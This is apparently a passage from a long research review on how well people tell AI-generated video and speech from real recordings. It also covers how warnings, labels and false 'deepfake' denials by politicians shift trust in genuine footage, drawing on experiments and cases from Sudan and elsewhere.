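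Runway announced that fewer than 10% of people could tell its videos from real ones, based on a test in which only 99 participants judged at least 15 of 20 clips correctly. Someone who can judge 65% of such clips correctly would score that high only about one time in four, so many of the people who fell short may have had some skill. Runway profits from the belief that its videos pass for real, but the test's design looks fair, and independent tests have given similar figures.

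*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has the best sample. It tested 973 American adults in November 2025, with quotas to match the population by age, gender and race. Each person judged 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney and half real footage of the same subjects. Accuracy was 62.5% overall, 63.5% on real clips and 61.5% on generated ones.

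Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, used 87 people and 36 silent clips to compare three ways of making fake video. Viewers caught 79% of the clips that a generator had animated from a still picture, 49% of those in which AI had extended the edges of real footage, and 43% of those generated from text alone. They judged 64% of the real clips correctly. In DF26, by contrast, clips made from a picture were harder to catch than clips made from text (35% caught against 47%) among the open generators that could work both ways.

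The most likely explanation is that Sarfraz and colleagues used a different generator for each method, so their 79% may reflect the generator more than the method. They animated pictures with an earlier Lightricks model. Its successor, LTX 2.3, made the clips that volunteers in DF26 caught 25.2% of the time. The fall from 79% to 25% doesn't measure progress, because the clips had different subjects (films, historical scenes and nature in one test, people talking in the other). It does show that a known weakness of one model can be little help in spotting its successor's videos a year later.

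In a test by Sarfraz and colleagues, exactly half the clips were AI-generated, and viewers gave that answer a little under half the time. These averages do not support the paper's conclusion that people were biased toward assuming clips were synthetic. Real nature footage was the exception, as viewers called 52% of it AI.

*Seeing is no longer Believing*, a study by Maastricht University students Sprenger, Vieira Sölter and colleagues, found the lowest overall accuracy, 52.4%. Its 109 participants each watched 20 silent clips, with the fakes made by Veo and Sora. They were least accurate on human faces (48.2%) and most accurate on crowds (61.9%), whereas Runway's participants found clips of people the easiest to judge. The study used a convenience sample, so it deserves less weight than the larger tests.

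### What a verdict of "looks real" is worth

A viewer's verdict is evidence about a clip, so it has a likelihood ratio. For the verdict "looks real", the ratio is the share of real clips viewers call real divided by the share of fakes they call real. In DF26 it is 76.0% ÷ 47.4%, or about 1.6. The table gives this ratio for the other tests, along with d′ and c, and includes the test of public figures with sound in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*.

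| Test | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Ratio for "looks real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DF26*, CelebDF++ clips | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.35 | +0.02 | 3.0 |
| *DF26*, DeepSpeak v2 clips | 69.8% | 27.2% | 1.13 | +0.04 | 2.4 |
| *DF26*, new generators | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 | +0.32 | 1.6 |
| Xue and colleagues | 61.5% | 36.5% | 0.66 | +0.02 | 1.6 |
| Runway | 56.1% | 42.0% | 0.36 | +0.02 | 1.3 |
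| Sarfraz and colleagues, text-to-video | 43% | 36% | 0.18 | +0.27 | 1.1 |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 72% | 21% | 1.40 | +0.11 | 2.9 |

Most of these d′ values pool all the viewers in a test, which can understate individual ability a little. Xue and colleagues calculated d′ person by person and got 0.66, and their pooled rates give 0.64, so the distortion is probably small.

In the mayor's case, a genuine clip surfaces half the time and a fake one time in ten. A viewer who hears that a clip exists but has not watched it should raise her belief from 10% to 36%. Watching it and thinking it looks real should raise her belief further, to 62% if the fakes she might face are like those in CelebDF++, 47% if they are like the DF26 fakes, and 42% if they are like Runway's. Watching the clip used to add a lot to knowing that it existed. It now adds rather little, and it adds nothing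 for the hardest clips, which LTX 2.3 made from pictures.

A verdict of "looks fake" is a bit more informative in DF26, with a ratio of 2.2 in favour of a fake, because viewers who spotted something odd were often right. In Runway's test, both verdicts have a ratio of about 1.3.

### Tests where viewers did better

People were much harder to fool in *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). ASMR videos are close-ups of hands cutting, tapping or brushing things, with crisp sounds that many people find soothing. Ten people, including video-generation researchers, judged a mix of real and generated ASMR videos and were right 87.5% of the time on average. Even against Veo 3.1-Fast, the best generator tested, their accuracy was 81%.

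This test was easier because the judges could hear the clips, some clips ran for more than 20 seconds, and the videos depend on objects touching each other, which generators handle badly. In one Sora 2 clip, a tomato kept its shape after the knife had gone through it, and in another the knife cut into the hand. Ten judges are too few for a precise figure, but the result suggests that a fake fight or car crash may be harder to make convincing than a fake speech. This matters because evidence in court often shows physical contact.

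Sound probably explains only part of the difference. In *Real or Synthetic?* (Klein, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), 36 people compared a real clip with a synthetic one and reliably picked out the synthetic one. They were most accurate when they could see the picture and least accurate when they had to rely on the sound. Eye-tracking showed that unnatural movement of living things drew their attention more than faulty textures did. Pairing clips also makes the task easier. A viewer with a d′ of 0.77 should get about 65% right when judging clips singly and about 71% when choosing between two. Outside a laboratory, viewers usually have no genuine version for comparison.

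Knowing the person on screen also helps. The 24 participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* saw a name and judged whether the speaker was that person. They were right 80.8% of the time and wrongly rejected only 9.6% of the genuine clips of familiar speakers. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, which used clips of public figures, people who paid attention to the voice judged 81% of the real videos and 69% of the fakes correctly. Both tests used speakers whose looks and voices are on public record, unlike those of a stranger filmed by a doorbell camera.

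### What the tests leave out

Hardly any recorded video evidence looks like the clips in these tests. Their real footage came from stock libraries, interviews and popular online videos, and DF26 excluded any clip with on-screen text or a second face. Security cameras and shaky phones produce dim, blurred and heavily compressed pictures, which could hide the flaws that viewers rely on to spot synthetic video. Poor quality could hurt judgments of real footage just as much, since it can look like tampering.

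Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Seeing Believing?* that 41% of viewers thought a genuine educational video had been digitally altered after the researchers delayed its sound by one second, compared with 10% for the untouched version. The viewers were technically right, since the delay was a digital alteration, but ordinary recordings can develop the same fault by accident.

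Wegmann and colleagues also avoided telling people to look for fakes. In the last of their three 2023 experiments, 365 Americans watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video about viruses and then answered whether they thought it had been altered. Of those who saw the genuine video, 14% said yes, 39% did not know and 47% said no. Most tests do not allow "I don't know". If half of the undecided viewers had guessed "fake", the false alarm rate would have been about 34%, close to what Xue and colleagues found. Some false alarms in forced-choice tests therefore probably come from people who are guessing rather than people who suspect a fake. Among viewers of a version with a synthetic face and voice, 54% said it was altered. The researchers made that version with 2023 tools, so the result is weak evidence of how well people detect fakes made in 2026.

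Test clips are also shown without their source. Outside the laboratory, viewers can see who posted a clip, read what others say about it, look for another angle and wait a day before judging it. This helps most when the picture offers few clues. Xue and colleagues note that earlier work found accuracy to vary with the length of a video, so tests with five-second clips may understate how well people can judge a minute of footage.

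The tests also leave out some of a forger's advantages. Runway always used its generator's first attempt, but a forger can make fifty versions, keep the best one, and blur it until it looks like a phone recording. A forger can also target viewers who want the clip to be true. Partisans and jurors care whether a particular clip is real, which test volunteers rarely do, and jurors also have more time and better reasons to look closely. Nobody knows which of these effects is largest.

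The most artificial feature of the tests is that half the clips are fake. Volunteers in DF26 seem to have sensed this, since the number of clips they called real clustered around 15 out of 30. Their 24.0% false alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the same people dismiss footage on the evening news as fake.

The earlier benchmarks for how suspicious a viewer should be assumed a d′ of 1.37. At DF26's d′ of 0.77, the best strategy in an ordinary feed is to ignore appearances almost entirely. If 5% of clips are fake, a viewer using this strategy will wrongly flag about 1 in 100,000 real clips and catch about 3 in 10,000 fakes. If 20% are fake, she will flag about 1.5% of real clips and catch about 8% of fakes. In either case, she will learn far more from a clip's source than from examining the clip.

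### Training, practice and expertise

Practice with feedback helps a little. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged 40 clips, with sound, from each of two older deepfake collections. They learned after each answer whether they were right, and later judged the same clips again in a new order. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other.

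Those gains are small for people who had already been told the answer to every clip, and some may come from memory rather than skill. Participants changed their minds on roughly three clips in ten, sometimes from a right answer to a wrong one. They improved by catching more fakes, and their false alarm rate did not change. A trainer would want that result, but a test on the same clips cannot show whether the improvement would carry over to a new generator.

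Training can also make people reject real material. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), participants who learned the typical flaws of fake face pictures got better at catching fakes in nine of ten conditions. However, general training, unlike training on a specific model, made them worse at recognising real pictures when the fakes came from certain models. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons with 1,200 Americans. The lessons, which included written tips, a game and an explanation of how generators work, improved people's judgment of pictures by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real ones. Both studies used still pictures, which people can search for flaws at leisure, and lessons about flaws stop working once new models no longer produce them.

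Familiarity with AI seems to help too. In Xue and colleagues' study, participants who used AI tools more or rated their own AI literacy higher judged the clips more accurately, but they also overestimated their ability by more. Older participants did worse but felt no less capable. The Maastricht students found no link between age and accuracy, though with 109 people they could easily have missed one.

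Some people may have a real talent for telling real video from synthetic video, but short tests exaggerate how many do. In Xue and colleagues' sample, the top quarter got 82% right and the bottom quarter 45%. But each person judged only 18 clips, so luck alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with the 13.7 observed. True ability probably has a standard deviation of about 8 points, which would make most of the gap between the top and bottom quarters chance. Identifying talented viewers would take a much longer test.

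Combining several people's judgments of a clip reduces the chance of calling a real video fake. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* collected ten judgments on each of 96 videos. Its crowd workers rarely called authentic videos fake but missed many manipulated ones, and combining their answers made the verdicts steadier but did not catch the fakes that most of them had missed. This happens because a majority vote favors the more common answer. If 24% of viewers reject a genuine clip, a majority of eleven independent viewers will reject it only about 3% of the time, but if only 25% of viewers catch a fake, the majority will also catch it only about 3% of the time.

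## Whether exposure to fakes makes people doubt real footage

Before video generators improved, Americans believed video only somewhat more readily than text. In the spring of 2021, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues gave 7,609 people a random selection of messages from 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19 (*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, 2021). For each message, the researchers randomly assigned each person to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript or receive nothing. Those who watched or read it then rated whether the event had really happened, for example whether Senator Bernie Sanders had said that public colleges should be free.

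Watching the video instead of reading the transcript raised belief by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the COVID clips, so a typical viewer was more convinced than about 60% of readers. Video had a much smaller advantage, about 0.1 standard deviations, in changing people's opinions on the issue itself.

Repeating this test with the same clips would show whether video has lost some of its advantage, but nobody seems to have done it. Researchers have instead tested whether seeing fakes, or being warned about them, makes people doubt real footage soon afterwards.

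### Early experiments on fakes and warnings

In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published an experiment with 2,005 British adults, using a BuzzFeed deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. One group saw the full clip, which ends by revealing that the comedian Jordan Peele supplied the voice, and two groups saw shortened versions without that ending. Only 15% to 17% of each group believed Obama had said it. But about 36% of those who saw a shortened version were unsure, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full clip, and those who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media.

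*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, found only eight experiments in which deepfakes measurably changed beliefs, and it counts this experiment among the few that concern beliefs about authentic information. But the drop in trust was tiny, about 0.015 points on a four-step scale, calculated by multiplying the rise in uncertainty by how much lower trust was among people who were unsure. Every group in the experiment saw a deepfake, and no participant judged a genuine video.

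*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments from 2020 that included genuine videos. Half the participants saw a short warning above the clip, which said that computers could now make people "appear to say things they've never said". The warning did not label that particular clip as fake.

In one experiment, 1,396 people watched a fictional politician promise to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some saw a real recording of the actor and others saw a face-swapped version. On a seven-point scale, a warning raised belief that the clip was a deepfake by 0.5 points for the fake and by 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between those two effects could be due to chance, but the warning did not help people tell the clips apart.

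The other experiment used a genuine 2002 clip of Mitt Romney promising to protect a woman's right to choose, a surprising position for a Republican. Among viewers who saw no warning, 24.2% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 34.6% of those who saw one. The warning also cut the share who later said Romney had ever supported abortion access by 14.1 percentage points. Viewers saw the warning immediately before the clip, so it probably had a larger effect than a news story read a week earlier would.

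People who know that a fake is present also often suspect authentic videos. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched four authentic videos and one deepfake after a warning that at least one was fake. Nearly half picked more than one video as fake, and only 21.6% picked the deepfake alone.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed Americans a real recording, staged as secret footage, of an actor playing a local official who admits to a bribe. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not make the recording seem more fake. Ratings of how fake it seemed fell from 0.33 to −0.18 on a scale from −3 to +3, a difference small enough to be chance. But viewers' belief that the man was guilty fell from 2.18 to 1.49. They relied less on the recording without being more inclined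 to call it fake, so measuring only how often people call real videos fake may understate the damage.

The same warning cut belief in guilt from 2.14 to 0.73 for a deepfake of the confession, about twice the drop for the real video. This suggests the warning was somewhat helpful, but with about 40 people in each group, the difference between the two effects is uncertain.

### The same speech test in 2021 and 2026

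These experiments compare groups at one point in time. To learn whether people have become more suspicious over the years, researchers need to repeat the same test, and the closest anyone has come is with sound. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated an online listening game from 2021. Players hear a clip of English speech, replay it as often as they like, and answer "real" or "fake", and then the game reveals the right answer. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from the published accuracies.

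| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Speech generators tested | 13 | 138 |
| Fake clips called fake (hit rate) | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips called fake (false alarm rate) | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Listeners' accuracy on fakes hardly changed, while their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong call this a skepticism shift and conclude that listeners are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but increasingly distrust real speech.

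The recalculation supports only half of that. Sensitivity fell by about a quarter, so players did get worse at telling real speech from fake. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes, about 80% at the new false alarm rate, but they caught 71%. If their sensitivity had fallen but they had stayed as cautious about answering "fake" as the 2021 players, they would have caught only about 62%. Better fakes and a greater readiness to answer "fake" roughly cancelled out in the hit rate, so detection looked unchanged.

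The greater readiness to answer "fake" need not come from distrust that players brought with them. The mix of clips is one possible cause. The game was supposed to play real and fake clips equally often, but the overall accuracy of 68.7% in 2026 fits the two separate accuracies only if about 65% of the clips were fake. The accuracies that Müller and Choong give for newer and older generators imply the same share. Players learned the answer after every clip, so they could have noticed that fakes were more common. Someone with a d′ of 0.92 who knew the mix and wanted the best score should have called more than half of the real clips fake. (The 2021 accuracies on real and fake clips are too close together to reveal that year's mix.)

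The real recordings probably differed too. In 2026 they came from three collections, two of which appeared after the 2021 game. Background noise or an unfamiliar accent can make genuine speech sound fake. The fakes were also harder. Players caught 61.3% of those from commercial services but over 75% of those from some older kinds of generator, and the game deliberately played hard fakes more often than easy ones. A player who has just mistaken several convincing fakes for real speech has good reason to doubt the next clip.

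Finally, the players chose to take part and tended to be young. They were also anonymous, so some may have played in both years. A game about spotting deepfakes may also have attracted a different sort of person in 2021, when fewer people had heard of them.

For these reasons, 8.6 points is more likely to overstate the growth in distrust than to understate it. With this many judgments, chance is not a plausible explanation. Müller and Choong released the 2026 judgments with the source of each clip and its position in the player's session, so other researchers can check some of the alternatives. The case that players brought their distrust from outside the game would be stronger if they already misjudged many real clips in their first few rounds, before the feedback could teach them anything, and weaker if one collection of recordings accounts for most of the errors.

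Nobody appears to have repeated a video test this way. Comparing the one-off video tests by date does not reliably show a trend, because their false alarm rates differ by more than twice the change in the speech game, and much of that variation comes from the choice of clips.

### What happens after people watch AI video

*Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment at the MIT Media Lab with 100 participants. Some watched AI-generated videos and the rest watched videos made by people, then both groups watched videos made by people. The group that had seen AI-generated videos reported more doubt about the later, authentic videos and less confidence in their own judgment, even though the researchers had clearly disclosed which videos were AI-generated.

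This is the most direct evidence that doubt spreads from synthetic to real video, and it suggests that honest labelling does not prevent it. But it comes from one small experiment with about 50 people per group, which could reliably detect only effects of roughly half a standard deviation or more. Small studies that do find an effect tend to exaggerate its size. The experiment also measured how much doubt people reported, not how many real clips they rejected.

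Some of that doubt may have been justified, since people who have just seen how realistic AI video can be should expect more convincing fakes. The experiment cannot show whether their doubt was excessive.

Being fooled seems to have a similar effect. Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024), in *After Deception*, tested 951 people in Germany with real or fake audio, video and 360-degree video. People who learned that they had just seen or heard a deepfake found media less credible, whatever the format, while those given authentic material did not. Confidence in telling real from fake was more fragile, changing even among those given authentic material.

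Suspicion also changes how people watch. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched five-second clips of things like burning matches and rolling balls. Half the clips were real, and Veo 3.1 generated the other half. Participants first watched 20 clips to describe them, then another 20 to say which were AI-generated.

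Eye movements were nearly the same for real and AI clips, but they changed with the task. When people were looking for fakes, their eyes made longer jumps across the AI clips and rested for less time on each spot. In one AI clip, a burning stick pops a balloon while, elsewhere, one stick turns into two. People watching normally looked mostly at the balloon, while those looking for AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the faulty stick.

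Watching the corners of a clip helps viewers catch fakes, but a viewer who does this with a genuine clip may miss part of what happened in it. Everybody did the detection task second, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference. Participants were right 66.4% of the time. They called about 31% of real clips fake according to the paper's text, or about 36% according to the caption of its results figure, which disagrees with the text about which error was more common.

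### Labels can move doubt around

In principle, labelling fakes should make viewers trust genuine footage more. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clips in a feed are fake and the platform labels 40 of them. Only 10 of the remaining 960 clips are then fake, about 1% instead of 5%, so viewers have good reason to trust an unlabelled clip more than before. If the platform labels only 5 of the fakes, about 4.5% of the unlabelled clips are still fake, and viewers would be wrong to trust them much more.

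Warnings on some items seem to make people less skeptical of the rest. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work on this "implied truth effect", which persists even after researchers explain how the labelling works. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated pictures. But participants became more willing to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures, and more skeptical of true claims that came with labelled AI pictures. The labels shifted belief according to whether a person or AI had made the picture, even though the question was whether the claim was true.

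Labelling everything AI has touched can therefore harm genuine reporting, because a news organisation that discloses using AI to sharpen a real recording may lose credibility. The effect appears modest in written news. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative sample of British adults, found that people rated an article as less accurate when it carried an AI label, but the label had few other effects.

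Falsely labelling a real video as a deepfake creates more doubt than a general warning does, though the evidence on how much more is inconsistent. In the bribery experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky falsely told some viewers that the real recording was a deepfake, and its average fakeness rating rose to 0.97, more than a point above the rating with a general warning. In their experiment with 223 British participants, the same false label on a real video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating a burger made no clear difference to whether people thought it was fake. The two experiments differed in the clip, the country and the date, so it is hard to say why the results differed.

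A denial by the person on camera can act like a false label. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that when a politician falsely called a genuine video a deepfake, the video seemed more fake but trust in the media did not directly fall, so doubt about one video doesn't necessarily spread to the media in general.

### Lessons that teach people to spot fakes

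Media literacy lessons have the same problem as warnings, because teaching people how convincing fakes are also gives them a reason to doubt everything. Geissler and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which tips for spotting fake pictures made people worse at recognising real ones. They found no such loss from their own five lessons, either immediately or two weeks later, though their statistical checks could not rule out a small one. The improvement in catching fakes was no longer significant after two weeks.

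Whether a lesson about fakes makes people doubt real footage probably depends on its content. The warning Ternovski and colleagues used gave people a reason to be suspicious but nothing to look for, so they could only trust all videos less. Lessons that point out specific flaws, or let people practise and see the answers, give them some basis for accepting a clip as well as rejecting it. Ternovski and colleagues suggest directing attention to a video's source, advice that should stay useful longer than any list of flaws.

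A field experiment at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* shows that doubt can lead people to use reliable sources more. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. The readers' trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations, but their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards. Five months later, the newspaper had kept 1.1% more subscribers among them, cutting the cancellation rate by about a third.

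Campante and colleagues argue that a newspaper that checks its pictures is worth more when unchecked ones are unreliable, even to readers who trust it slightly less than before. These readers already used a respected newspaper, so the result may not hold for people who get their video from strangers' accounts. Still, it is one of the few results here based on behavior outside a survey, and it suggests that people changed where they look for proof, with no sign that they gave up on it.

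### How long the doubt lasts

Most of these experiments measured doubt within minutes, and Ternovski and colleagues say that how quickly it fades is an open question. The closest evidence concerns other effects. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, the harm that deepfakes did to politicians' images had mostly faded within a week, and the skills that Geissler and colleagues taught faded within two weeks. The newspaper's subscribers behaved differently for five months, but people may keep a subscription out of habit after forgetting why they wanted it.

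The doubt caused by a single warning or batch of AI videos therefore probably fades within days or weeks. But people now see synthetic video far more often than that, and doubt that is renewed every day has no time to fade. Ternovski and colleagues expected that heavier news coverage might increase skepticism more, but also thought that people who see deepfakes regularly might react less strongly to a warning. It would help to separate these possibilities if an experiment gave people a realistic feed for several months and randomly varied the share of AI clips. The experiment would need to test participants on genuine footage from outside the feed, since a viewer can learn to distrust one app without distrusting a recording from a street camera.

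## Public figures who call real recordings fake

A politician caught on camera can claim the clip is AI-generated and hope that voters already distrust video enough to agree. How often such denials work is a fair measure of how much people still accept recordings as proof. Researchers have tested false denials in experiments, and politicians in several countries have since made them in practice.

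### Experiments with false denials

For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but in two of the experiments 3,467 people watched the clip, while others read a version made from its transcript.

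Some participants then saw a reply that the researchers had written in the politician's name, while a comparison group saw none. One false reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another blamed the politician's opponents. Everyone then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

Falsely calling a text report fake raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when the politician appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when the politician blamed opponents. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of readers who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false denial. Opposition also fell among people from the other party.

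When the evidence was on video, three of the four comparisons showed no clear gain in support. The exception was in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change since 2021: the midterm elections had just heightened partisan feeling, and the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%.

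The evidence that video resists denial is weaker than it first appears. In 2021 the difference between text and video was barely statistically significant. The video groups in 2022 had about 700 people each, which gave only about a 50% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.1 standard deviations. The politicians' replies also differed. Those facing a written report only had to call the story false, while those facing a clip had to call it a deepfake, which was a stranger claim in 2021 than it is now.

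It is also unclear whether the denials worked by changing what people believed. In one text experiment, 44% of readers who saw no reply believed the politician "really said" the offensive words, compared with about 35% of those who saw a denial. The earlier experiments, which asked about belief less precisely, found no consistent change. Another text experiment compared three replies. Claiming misinformation beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead over a plain denial was small enough to be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from denial itself, which is much older than AI. Schiff and colleagues also found that a fact-check can eliminate the gain.

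All of this fieldwork ended before generators such as Veo 3 and Sora 2 appeared. In 2022, deepfakes were rare and hard to make, so participants who doubted that a clip was a deepfake were usually right. The experiments give forecasters a starting point for trust in video but don't measure its present level.

Grohmann and colleagues have come closest to repeating the video test. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk, then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 when they lied and about 3.0 when they apologised.

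That gap is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the advantage that a false denial had over an apology when Schiff and colleagues tested text. Much of it probably reflects the damage done by confessing, since apologising for appearing drunk at work confirms doubts about a politician's competence. No group saw the clip without a reply, so the experiment cannot show whether lying works better than saying nothing. Viewers' belief that the clip had been manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the effect.

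The lie also made the footage seem more fake. On a scale where 4 means "undecided" and 7 means "technically manipulated", the average rating was 3.7 after an apology and 4.7 after a false denial. For one of the two politicians, the average was 4.1 even after the apology, so viewers were undecided about a clip that the politician had just accepted as real. Slurred speech may have looked like tampering to these viewers, who did not know the speakers. Grohmann and colleagues note that about half the clips in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made the clips harder to deny.

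Some viewers doubt real recordings even when the public figure hasn't called them fake. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) reports that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the clips showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

### A denial that failed in Sudan

In July 2023, three months into Sudan's civil war, the politician Mubarak Ardol posted a "joint public statement" on X saying that rivals had used AI to make a leaked audio recording of him and two other men. In the recording, the men expressed unpopular views about the country's 2018 revolution. Later investigations found the recording authentic. Because it was audio only, the case is indirect evidence about trust in video.

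In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) collected the most-liked replies to that post, dropped those containing profanity, and labelled the rest by hand in three passes. Mohamed counted a reply as "distrusting" if it rejected the claim that AI had made the recording. Of the 105 replies, 96 (91.4%) were distrusting, 3 were uncertain and 2 believed Ardol.

Mohamed then gave each distrusting reply one to three themes. The published percentages are shares of all theme labels, and they fit a total of 128. If that total is right, about 45 of the 96 replies argued that AI had not made the recording, about 30 demanded that Ardol take responsibility, and about 21 cited his bad reputation. A few mocked him as too unimportant to fake.

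Mohamed concludes that loyalties and the source's reputation mattered more than technical clues. The evidence for this is stronger in a second case, a fake recording from March 2024 in which Sudan's army chief appeared to order attacks on civilians. Most of the 106 replies to the broadcaster who posted it were also distrusting (82.1%), but only 10.3% of the labels concerned AI, while 37% concerned distrust of the broadcaster. Some people believed the fake and defended what the general seemed to be saying. In Ardol's case, the most common single theme was doubt that AI could have produced the recording, at 35.2% of the labels, while the themes about his accountability, reputation and importance added up to 45%.

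The technical argument for believing the recording was sensible in 2023 but is weaker now. According to one reply, the recording's three speakers, overlapping voices and background GPS device were too hard for AI at that stage. Generators can now produce such sound, so opinion would probably be more divided if the same recording leaked today.

The 91.4% figure is also weak evidence of Sudanese opinion in general. People who reply to a politician's post are more vocal than those who scroll past, and ranking by likes favours replies the crowd already agrees with. Dropping profanity may have removed some of Ardol's angriest critics. One researcher interpreted all the replies, and a reply could count as distrusting because it doubted the overall story rather than the audio.

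The same study describes a much more successful false claim. Early in the war, army supporters said that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that footage of him alive was fake. Some said the footage was made with AI, while others said it showed a double or a humanoid robot. Detection tests contradicted the AI claim. Yet when the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports questioned 378 people who had seen a later video of him, only 52.6% believed it was real.

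The gap between the two cases is large, although survey answers and replies on X are different measures. Ardol had an obvious motive to lie, and few of those replying admired him. Many people had a reason to want Hemedti dead, and a third of the people Beam Reports surveyed said the news of his death had made them happy.

### Denials and doubts in 2025 and 2026

The human rights organisation WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts who examine suspicious files. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, by two of its staff (Wojciak and anlen, 2025), describes that year's cases, and WITNESS (2026) added others in a submission to Meta's Oversight Board. The table also draws on a commentary in Poynter (2026) and on Liberty Nation's *Deepfake Defense*, an opinion piece and the weakest of these sources.

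| Recording | Doubt or denial | Who checked | Outcome | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked call of Bolivia's former president Evo Morales, 2025 (audio) | Suspected AI fake | The Force's experts, including a Spanish linguist | Judged authentic | Wojciak and anlen |
| Russian negotiator Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture, 2025 | Suspected AI fake | The Force's detection models | No verdict, because the resolution was too low | Wojciak and anlen |
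| US strike on a boat in the Caribbean, 2025 | Venezuela's communications minister called it "very likely" AI | No check reported | Claim left open | Liberty Nation |
| Benjamin Netanyahu in a coffee shop, 2026 | Many people online called it a deepfake | Fact-checkers | No evidence of manipulation, but wide disbelief | WITNESS |
| Alex Pretti's earlier encounter with federal agents, Minneapolis, 2026 | Commenters called it AI | Journalists | Treated as real, but many commenters disagreed | Poynter |

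The boat strike is the only one of these cases in which a named official denied that the video was real. Ordinary viewers, who had nothing to cover up, doubted the clips of Netanyahu and Pretti. Older cases fit the liar's dividend better. During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, a vice-presidential candidate said that an authentic recording of his own speech was doctored. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* describes an Indian politician who in 2023 called embarrassing audio clips AI-generated, although research teams agreed that at least one of the clips was authentic.

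The earlier video of Pretti surfaced within days of federal agents killing him. Around the same time, the White House posted a photograph of an arrested Minneapolis protester that had been altered to add tears and darken her skin. Viewers who knew this had some reason to be careful with other official images. When Donald Trump posted a photograph of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs, journalists hesitated to accept it, and the New York Times found that detection tools were little help.

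Officials can also deny what a recording shows without blaming technology. After cameras recorded Trump repeatedly saying Iceland when he meant Greenland, the White House press secretary told a reporter, "No he didn't". The experiment in which a plain denial worked about as well as a claim of misinformation suggests that this does a politician little harm.

Accounts of these cases almost never record how long it took to check the recording, though delay helps the person denying it because people can act on a false impression before it is corrected. In the Sudanese case, the main published analysis that Mohamed cites appeared in October 2024, fifteen months after Ardol's statement, though other investigations may have come sooner.

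Checking takes time partly because authenticity is hard to prove. One clear sign of tampering can expose a fake, but a file without one may still be fake, since the forger may have hidden the signs or an impersonator may have supplied the voice. In one Bolivian case, experts made their own AI clone of the businessman Marcelo Claure's voice to compare with a leaked recording. Copying and editing also make files harder to check. The Morales file was a recording of the leak playing on another device, and in Georgia software flagged a real video of protesters as AI because somebody had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle on it.

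### How many suspected fakes are real

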